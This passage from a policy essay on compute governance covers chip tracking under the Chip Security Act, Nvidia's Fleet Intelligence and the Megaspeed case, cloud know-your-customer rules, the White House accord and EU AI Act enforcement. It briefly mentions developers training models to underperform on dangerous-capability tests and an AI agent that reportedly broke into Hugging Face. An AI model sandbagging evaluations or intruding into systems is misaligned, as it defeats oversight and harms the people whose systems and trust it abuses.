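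Manufacturers might also have to report suspicious results. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not reached anyone barred from having it. Manufacturers would therefore have to report a chip that still did not respond after a reasonable time for repairs, or one that showed signs of tampering. Huizenga's June amendment says only that the rule "may" include this duty. If Commerce left it out, the Act would not require a manufacturer that noticed a thousand unresponsive chips to report them. The Standard's summary of the bill, from around the start of December, still described a duty to notify the government, so the final text may have restored the stronger version.

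Commerce could also waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and conflicted with national security, and if its other export powers had not dealt with competition from untracked foreign chips. It would have to send Congress its figures 30 days before a waiver.

### Locating a chip and switching it off

A government that finds a smuggled chip in Shenzhen gains useful information, but the chip's new owner can keep training models with it unless someone can disable it remotely. The Chip Security Act would not give anyone that power, as the news site Infobae notes. Huizenga's amendment states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside an approved area) or physical changes to the hardware for location checks. Commerce would therefore have no duty under the amendment to require these features,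 but the wording does not clearly forbid it from doing so.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, wants to go further and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require operating licences for advanced chips. An operating licence is a signed digital permission that a chip must hold to run. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Foster has not published the bill's text, so it isn't known who would issue the licences, how long they would last or what would happen when one expired.

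A licence that expires works differently from a kill switch. A kill switch works only if the chip receives a command, so a smuggler can defeat it by disconnecting the machine. If a licence lasts thirty days, the smuggler's chip stops on day thirty-one unless the issuer renews it. But a hospital's chip would also stop if the issuer's server failed or the issuer refused renewal for a bad reason. Because an issuer could shut down lawful users by not renewing their licences, some proposals would have several states sign the licences together.

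### How Nvidia's position changed

Tracking became an international dispute on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down. It published no proof. Over the following weeks, Chinese officials reportedly urged local companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and then told the largest technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip.

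Nvidia answered in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that such features would expose the chips to hackers and create other vulnerabilities, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). This is a good argument against secret access and remote shutdown, since anyone who stole the means of shutting down thousands of chips could do enormous damage. It is less persuasive against timing checks, because a signed reply shows how far the chip is from the server without giving anyone control over it, although any added software can contain mistakes.

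That difference may not reassure Chinese buyers. A foreign government that knows where every chip is can learn a lot about another country's industry and armed forces, even if it can't turn the chips off. Tracking can therefore reduce Nvidia's sales to lawful customers as well as to smugglers.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The customer installs a small open-source program on its servers. It reads technical measurements without changing anything and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers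 to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system also uses communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be. Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can also use cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine. Because the program runs on the customer's machine, a dishonest customer could remove it, and Nvidia would then have to find out why the chip had stopped reporting.

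The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In September, however, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that signals from the chips would be the cheapest of the permitted tracking mechanisms.

Nvidia avoided the question of feasibility when MIT Technology Review asked in early October. It replied that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the computing power China already had. Epoch AI's estimate, which covers undetected smuggling, suggests a larger problem. At its middle figure, smuggling would raise China's total stock of AI computing power by more than half.

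In November Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had been more forthcoming in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him describing the company's reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster, who supports the bill, was recalling a private conversation and said Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The association also represents many companies, some of which may find tracking harder than Nvidia does.

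Nvidia's next move made Foster's account easier to believe. On 30 November, the day before Huang's first interview with congressional investigators, Nvidia announced that neocloud providers outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds mainly rent out AI hardware, unlike Amazon or Microsoft, which sell a broad range of computing services. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia as saying that the software lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia can hardly maintain that locating its chips is infeasible while it offers software for government location audits.

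Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a small part of the world's stock, which equalled roughly 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the stock includes other companies' chips and counts each newer Nvidia chip as several H100s. The new requirement also leaves out many foreign buyers, such as universities and manufacturers that run their own machines. Nvidia promised to continue visiting customers after delivery, but gave no date for the software requirement. It has also disclosed no penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia can still apply pressure through its partnerships, since a headline in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* refers to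 a report that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

### What happened when Nvidia checked Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the Justice Department is investigating over suspected smuggling, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. It says it complies with export law and will cooperate with the American authorities. No court has found that it smuggled anything.

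Huang testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". Nvidia tried to inspect the chips it had shipped, but customers often leave equipment in boxes for weeks or months before installing it. Eventually, Huang said, Nvidia got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Its general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a list of companies Nvidia would not sell to. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* dates this to June 2025, so Megaspeed remained eligible to buy for at least five months after Huang learned of the investigations.

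In November 2025, five months after the ban, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying. Huang replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips. Nvidia could have distrusted Megaspeed enough to stop selling to it without having proof of a crime. But by saying publicly that Nvidia had found no diversion, without mentioning that a large customer had obstructed an inspection, Huang left investors and legislators with a more reassuring picture than Nvidia's own lawyers had.

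Huang has since acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He still says Nvidia has no proof against Megaspeed and was learning "in real time" about the companies connected with it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026). Separate evidence shows that the route can be complicated. The Malaysian site Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a Bloomberg report of Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to a former Megaspeed executive. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, then confirmed that it had first shipped the machines to an unnamed Malaysian customer.

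It was also unclear who was responsible for export compliance inside Nvidia. Lawmakers said that Huang had described Teter as responsible, but that Teter told them he was not in charge of it. This is Bovens's problem of many hands within a single company. Representative Brian Mast told reporters that Nvidia probably had the controls of a video-game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

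### Whether the seller should watch the buyer

At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott asked whether companies could hold America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The government can hardly provide that oversight without Nvidia's help. Nvidia knows how its chips store secret keys, can change their firmware, and works with the companies that build servers around them. Officials building a tracking system on their own would need years to acquire that knowledge, and might introduce the vulnerabilities that Nvidia warns about.

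Technical knowledge is less useful once a customer refuses to cooperate. When Megaspeed resisted inspection, Nvidia could stop future sales, but it could not obtain a search warrant or demand bank records. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He had an interest in sharing the blame, but the Megaspeed case supports him on this point.

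Nvidia also has reasons not to investigate diversion too closely. If it discovers diversion, it loses a customer, embarrasses itself and gives Congress a reason to pass tougher laws. Huang's central denial was that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it "believed" was diverting them. A company could truthfully say this if it asked its customers few questions. American export rules are meant to prevent such ignorance by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but prosecutors must still prove the avoidance.

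Fear of punishment has had some effect in the opposite direction. Nvidia is creating a chief compliance officer post that will report to both Huang and the board, and the board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia announced or disclosed these changes while both parties in Congress were investigating it. The changes suggest that the company responds to pressure from Congress, but they don't show how it will behave when Congress loses interest.

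A seller worried about scandal may also become too strict. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia as American controls tightened. That protects Nvidia from the next scandal but punishes lawful buyers, who have no independent body to appeal to. A neocloud whose tracking software fails cannot tell from Nvidia's announcement how long it has to fix it, or whether it will lose its supply.

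Nvidia could build the tracking mechanism, but it would be safer for someone else to judge the results. An independent operator could run the landmark servers and report every failed check directly to BIS, so that Nvidia never had to decide whether to believe a customer. Inspectors with no stake in the sale could then visit without warning. The Chip Security Act would allow Commerce to set up much of this, but the June amendment does not require it.

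Governments of the countries where the chips are located would still need some of the information. Malaysian police can enter a data centre in Malaysia and inspect the hardware, which neither Nvidia nor BIS can do without permission. But to help prevent illegal re-exports, the country's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has had to ask Nvidia which companies there buy its chips.

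## Cloud companies and voluntary industry agreements

Nvidia can check where a chip is, but the company that runs the data centre knows who is using it. It has the customer's name and payment details, measures their use for billing, and can close the account. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, a few cloud companies could monitor or stop much of the world's most advanced AI development. They might do this on a government's orders, under an agreement among themselves, or at their own discretion.

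### What a cloud company can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed making cloud companies intermediaries between the state and AI developers, much as banks already check customers' identities and report suspicious transfers. The proposal gives cloud companies four roles, some much easier than others.

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
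|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect models and data from theft | Adequate against opportunists, but not against persistent, well-funded attackers |
| Record keeping | Keep data on customers and their use of chips | High, since providers already do much of this |
| Verification | Check who customers are, what kind of work they run and how much compute it takes | Likely for large jobs, but not for details such as the training data |
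| Enforcement | Limit or cut off a customer's access | High for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

To estimate how much compute a customer could have used, the provider needs little more than its billing records:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Heim and colleagues, a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach that level, with the chips running at 34% of their peak speed. This estimate looks too high, because an H100's peak is 990 trillion operations a second and about 38,000 chips would be enough under the same assumptions. Very few customers rent even 38,000, so the provider would have to look closely at only a few accounts.

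The formula gives an upper limit, because the customer may have trained several small models instead of one large one. The pattern of activity helps to distinguish the two cases. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Cloud companies told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often collect such data already, to improve their service. In one experiment, software trained on this kind of data told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But researchers had run most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and had not tried to disguise them. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to the authorities. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that large customers declare what they are doing, and that the provider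 investigate when the measurements don't match the declaration.

A developer could also avoid reporting by splitting a training run among several providers, as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. Heim and colleagues think this would be hard. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the reporting threshold is just above today's largest models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each. This holds only while the threshold keeps pace with the largest models and developers keep making such large jumps. A developer who needed only twice the threshold could hide the run among three providers, unless the providers compared records.

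### The American know-your-customer rule

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. It applied to "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out basic computing power and storage. The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump signed one on the last full day of his first term, and it told the department to propose the identity checks (Justia, 2024). The other was President Biden's order on AI.

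Each provider would have had to write a customer identification programme like a bank's and report any foreign customer it knew was training a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department could have restricted access for particular foreigners or for customers in particular countries, according to the National Law Review. Providers that broke the rule would have faced civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements for IaaS Providers*.

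The identity checks covered every foreign customer, however small, but no American ones, although an American developer can also train a dangerous model. Heim and colleagues instead wanted checks on the few customers, foreign or domestic, who used enough compute for the most advanced systems. They also pointed out that the government had no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later.

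The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that the rule's definition of the services covered was incoherent and that its standards for an acceptable identification programme were too vague. It also argued that the department had misunderstood which companies have access to customer information.

Public comments closed on 29 April 2024. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed Commerce as processing them. Trump had revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks rested on Trump's own earlier order, so Commerce could in principle still finalize them. The department's export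 rules for chips now cover some of the same information, but mainly where companies from China or another embargoed country might be renting the chips.

### Why the providers need oversight themselves

A cloud company can cut off a customer even when no rule requires it to. In January 2021 Amazon Web Services dropped the social network Parler with little more than a day's notice, saying that Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. Parler sued, but ten days after the site went offline, a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service while the case continued. An AI developer in Parler's position would have had no faster or more independent way to appeal.

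Sastry and colleagues warn that compute controls could give a few actors great power. This is a strong reason not to let cloud providers alone decide who gets access. The public cannot remove the providers' executives, and the companies have their own interests in who gets compute. Google, for example, could use a safety rule as a pretext for holding back Anthropic, which is both its customer and its rival.

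A provider could also be too lenient. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so a provider that reported a violation might lose both computing revenue and some of the value of its investment. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such partnerships. When Google trains its own models on its own chips, there is no separate company to do the reporting.

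Their remedies include government spot checks, protection for whistleblowers, licences for cloud companies and a register of chip sales. They also suggest using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. They mention an appeal process only in passing, although a wrongly disconnected customer would need one within hours.

Foreign customers also worry that a provider checking on them for safety reasons may pass what it learns to its home government. In 2022 the United States used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report on a customer from an allied country to that country's own government. This would give those customers a familiar authority to complain to, but would not help customers in countries without such an agreement.

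### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company developing advanced models is to have four layers of controls and audits:

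1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

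The accord's wording is much weaker than the list suggests, because the signatories say only that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. A former official of CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticised this in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. CFIUS agreements must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable, and a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The official found the word "will" only where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards. Another sentence, which IANS quotes, is somewhat firmer: "each of our companies are committed to doing this." But the accord has no penalties, and a company that ignored all four layers would break no law. If it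 told customers that it was complying, it might face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. The board is a forum in Bovens's terms, but it is part of the company it is supposed to judge. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law at some point. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but didn't explain what it could do.

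Google's promises under the accord are about its models, and none of the four layers concerns chips, data centres or the people who rent them. Google could follow the accord and still rent 50,000 chips to a developer with no safeguards. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Neither did Lisa Su of AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. Of the three companies that receive two-thirds of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, only Google signed.

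Nvidia's signature doesn't fill this gap, even though the company supplies most of the other signatories, because the accord applies to the AI models Nvidia develops. Huang made no promise in it to track chips or to stop supplying a developer that failed its audit, commitments that would have given the audits real force. Nvidia does gain a place at the meetings where the companies will set standards. It could contribute technical knowledge there, but it also has a commercial interest in standards that don't reduce the number of chips its customers buy.

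### Industry coordination and antitrust law

AI companies already had a place to discuss safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members therefore included the two big cloud companies that later stayed out of the accord. The Forum supports safety research and publishes recommended practices, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about risks. It cannot fine members, inspect their data centres or cut off their supply of chips, and any member can leave.

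Even sharing information can be legally risky for competitors. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues for private regulators in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says companies need a trusted intermediary to share information and that the Forum already serves as one.

An agreement between AI companies to limit compute would be legally risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. OpenAI and Google can each decide independently to delay a training run, but if they agreed not to train models above a certain size, a court could treat this as a pact to restrict supply. Customers could sue for three times their losses, and in the worst cases the government could prosecute executives.

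Good intentions would be a weak defence under antitrust law. An American engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that competitors may not defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The companies would need Congress to make an exception. The President's signature on the accord would not protect them either. In 1940 the Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high, although they said federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it.

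Cloud companies face the same problem. Amazon can refuse on its own to serve a reckless developer, but if Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to refuse, the developer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Heim and colleagues note that antitrust law might also make it harder for providers to share the records they would need to detect a training run split among them.

The companies have lawful ways to coordinate. They can lobby together for a law that limits everyone, and they can probably agree on how to test a model for biological risks without agreeing on how many models to build. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor and supervise voluntary agreements between companies, and gives those that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. An agreement on compute might qualify if the administration considered it necessary for national defence, though this would again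 make the companies dependent on the President.

Antitrust law can hinder safety efforts, but it also protects smaller companies and customers from agreements that restrict competition. The largest developers would gain from a limit that their smaller rivals couldn't meet, and they could easily describe it as a precaution. Start-ups and customers have no vote in the Forum or at the accord's meetings, but they can sue over an illegal agreement.

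### Licensed private regulators

Ball's proposal would give private oversight some of the legal force that the accord lacks. A legislature would create a commission to license private regulators with technical expertise and independence from the industry. Each regulator would publish safety and security standards and carry out annual audits of the developers that signed up with it. Joining would be voluntary, but a certified developer could not be sued when somebody else misused its model to cause injury or damage. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if the regulator withdrew its certificate. The commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence.

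Ball prefers several competing regulators because he expects a single government agency to be slow and easy to influence. AI companies would lobby it, and so would lawyers, doctors, teachers and other professionals whose work AI might replace. He also doubts that Congress would fund it properly, because BIS has long had to enforce export controls with too little money and outdated computer systems. Private regulators could pay for scarce experts, use AI in their own inspections, and specialise in particular kinds of model. If one became needlessly expensive, its clients could move to another.

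He opposes using chips to control AI developers inside the United States. He says a mechanism that checked a chip's calculations for signs of misuse would be "a government-mandated security vulnerability", and at worst would let the government monitor all AI computing. He cites the Chinese hackers who got into American telephone networks, partly through wiretapping systems that the law required. This is a serious argument against any device that can read or stop a chip's work. It is much weaker against the location checks in the Chip Security Act, which reveal only how far away a chip is, or against cloud records that companies already keep for billing.

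The obvious objection to Ball's plan is that developers would choose their own regulators and probably pay them. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own mortgage securities and could switch to a more generous agency. A private regulator might lose much of its income if it gave its biggest client a failing assessment.

Ball argues that a careful developer would avoid a regulator known for being lax. If one of that regulator's clients caused a major disaster, the commission could revoke the regulator's licence, and all its other clients would lose their legal protection too. To keep regulators independent, he suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from regulators' boards, and capping how many former industry employees a regulator can hire. He doesn't say who should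 pay the regulators, though he thinks philanthropists would support some of them. Philanthropic money would help if it didn't come from people who got rich from AI.

The threat of revocation is also less convincing when a regulator has many important clients. If one private body certified Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and the commission would be under great pressure not to revoke it. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" for serious misconduct. It would normally come after the harm, so prevention would depend mostly on the yearly audits.

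In exchange for these audits, people outside the industry would lose some of their right to sue. If a criminal used an AI model to steal someone's savings, for example, the victim could no longer sue a certified developer for making the theft easy. Ball replies that lawsuits are a poor way to compensate people, because only about half of the money reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. But that scheme pays victims from a public fund, which Ball's plan lacks. As a compromise, he suggests that the developer's protection would weaken or end above a certain number of deaths or amount of damage, such as $500 million.

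Because certification is voluntary, a reckless developer could stay outside the system and still rent as many chips as it wanted. Cloud companies could prevent this by asking for a certificate before renting out enough chips for a very large training run, much as Heim and colleagues propose that they check for a government licence. Each provider would have to decide separately to do this, or a law would have to require it of all of them. Such a law would make certification compulsory for anyone who needed the largest clusters, and a developer refused a certificate would then need a right of appeal to someone other than the regulator that refused it.

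## The European Union's compute threshold

Ball's plan would let developers choose whether to accept outside regulation, whereas the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is mandatory. It imposes duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) in the EU, and extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced models. The Act identifies those models mainly by the compute used to train them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, so a body above the state already regulates AI by compute.

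The EU regulates AI models but does not control the chips. The Commission cannot deny anyone chips, switch them off or halt a training run in the United States. Even inside the EU, the Dutch government decides on export licences for ASML's chipmaking machines.

### What happens at 10²⁵ FLOP

The extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

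Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, about that of an H100, and gets 40% of that speed in practice:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Large developers can now reach the threshold much faster. OpenAI would have reached it in about four hours if it had put all of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents into one training run at the end of 2025. A Chinese company limited to 750 H100s, roughly the number a foreign data centre may offer Chinese customers without an American licence, would need more than a year.

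Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the number of models above the threshold is uncertain. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025, and the total must have grown since. Far fewer companies make these models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in 2026 that the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

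Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. As the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, the Act is based on the assumption that developers plan large training runs far enough ahead to know they will cross it. In its notification, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must base the argument on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

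The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include compute, the size of the model and the size of its training data. The developer of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but must give new reasons.

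Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models above the threshold must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and the hardware they run on, as Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* explains. Systemic risks include biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

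Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

### Whether training compute is a good guide to danger

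Critics of the threshold can point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. For most language models, training takes about six FLOP for each parameter (or weight) and each token (a fragment of text). Two of the six come from running the text through the model and four from working out how to adjust it. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and its main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens:

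6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a third of the threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that rivalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. A model close to the best in the world could therefore have fallen outside the presumption.

Training compute also leaves out the compute used to run a model. A model that reasons for longer can often solve harder problems without further training. And the threshold covers only general-purpose models, so it misses dangerous narrow ones.

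The threshold also covers models far less capable than the newest ones. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A developer that trained a similar model today would still have to notify the Commission and argue that it was harmless.

Defenders of the threshold mainly reply that it only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial figure for capturing the most advanced models. Developers can calculate training compute before a run begins, but nobody can fully test a model until it exists. Developers might also train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, but they would find it harder to hide months of computing on thousands of chips from anyone who could inspect the billing records. The Act allows for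 correcting errors in both directions, since developers can rebut the presumption for a model above the threshold and the Commission can designate a model below it.

This is a good defence of using compute as a first filter, but changing the number won't remove both errors. A higher threshold would exclude unremarkable models but also miss more of the powerful ones that were trained efficiently. Lowering it would catch a future model like DeepSeek's, along with many harmless ones. As algorithms improve, the Commission will probably have to designate more models individually, which gives its officials more discretion than a fixed number does. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but the text in force on 27 July 2026 still had the original figure.

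### The powers in force since August 2026

The AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). It can start by asking a developer for documents and other information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Before an evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

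The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedures and lets the Commission demand a model's source code, its weights and access to the computers that host it. This access can exceed what the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would reveal what the testers were doing. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer concerned during the previous year. Under the White House accord, by contrast, each company can choose its own auditor.

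Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer take safety measures, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

These steps could take months, so the procedural regulation adds a faster one. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer initially appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can order it to keep the model off the market before formal proceedings begin. A developer might dispute this power in court, since Article 93 mentions only requests and the Commission set out the emergency orders in a procedural regulation.

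The Commission first used its powers in late August 2026, some weeks after an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. It sent one set of questions about safety and another about copyright and training data. Virkkunen said about 20 companies received the second set, though Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives more than 30. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients.

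The safety questions covered protection against theft and attack, independent evaluations, and monitoring after release. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Companies need not answer a "simple" request about some other kinds of AI system, but Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to reply.

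In September the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. By early December, the Commission was known to have asked questions and made preparations for enforcement, but no penalties were known.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to do much more soon. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Bertuzzi's *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (2026) reports that an official complained in March 2026 that larger companies were reluctant to share information,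 even the compulsory summary of training data.

### Parliament, governments and the Court of Justice

Each member state proposes one member of the Commission, and the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, must approve the Commission as a whole. Parliament can also dismiss the Commission by a two-thirds majority. In 1999 the entire Commission resigned over mismanagement before Parliament could dismiss it. But Parliament cannot dismiss only the commissioner in charge of AI, and it is very unlikely to dismiss the whole Commission over one company's model.

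Parliament has a more practical check on the threshold itself. Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts from every member state before changing the number. Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, then have three months in which either can block the change. Either can also take away the Commission's power to make such changes. BIS, by comparison, put its November rule into effect after three days and invited comments afterwards.

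Developers can go to court, which is the EU system's clearest advantage over American export licensing. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must set out its preliminary findings, give the developer at least 21 days to answer, and let the developer's outside lawyers and experts examine the file, with some exceptions. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. It can also annul other unlawful Commission decisions, such as a wrongful designation, and in urgent cases suspend them until it rules.

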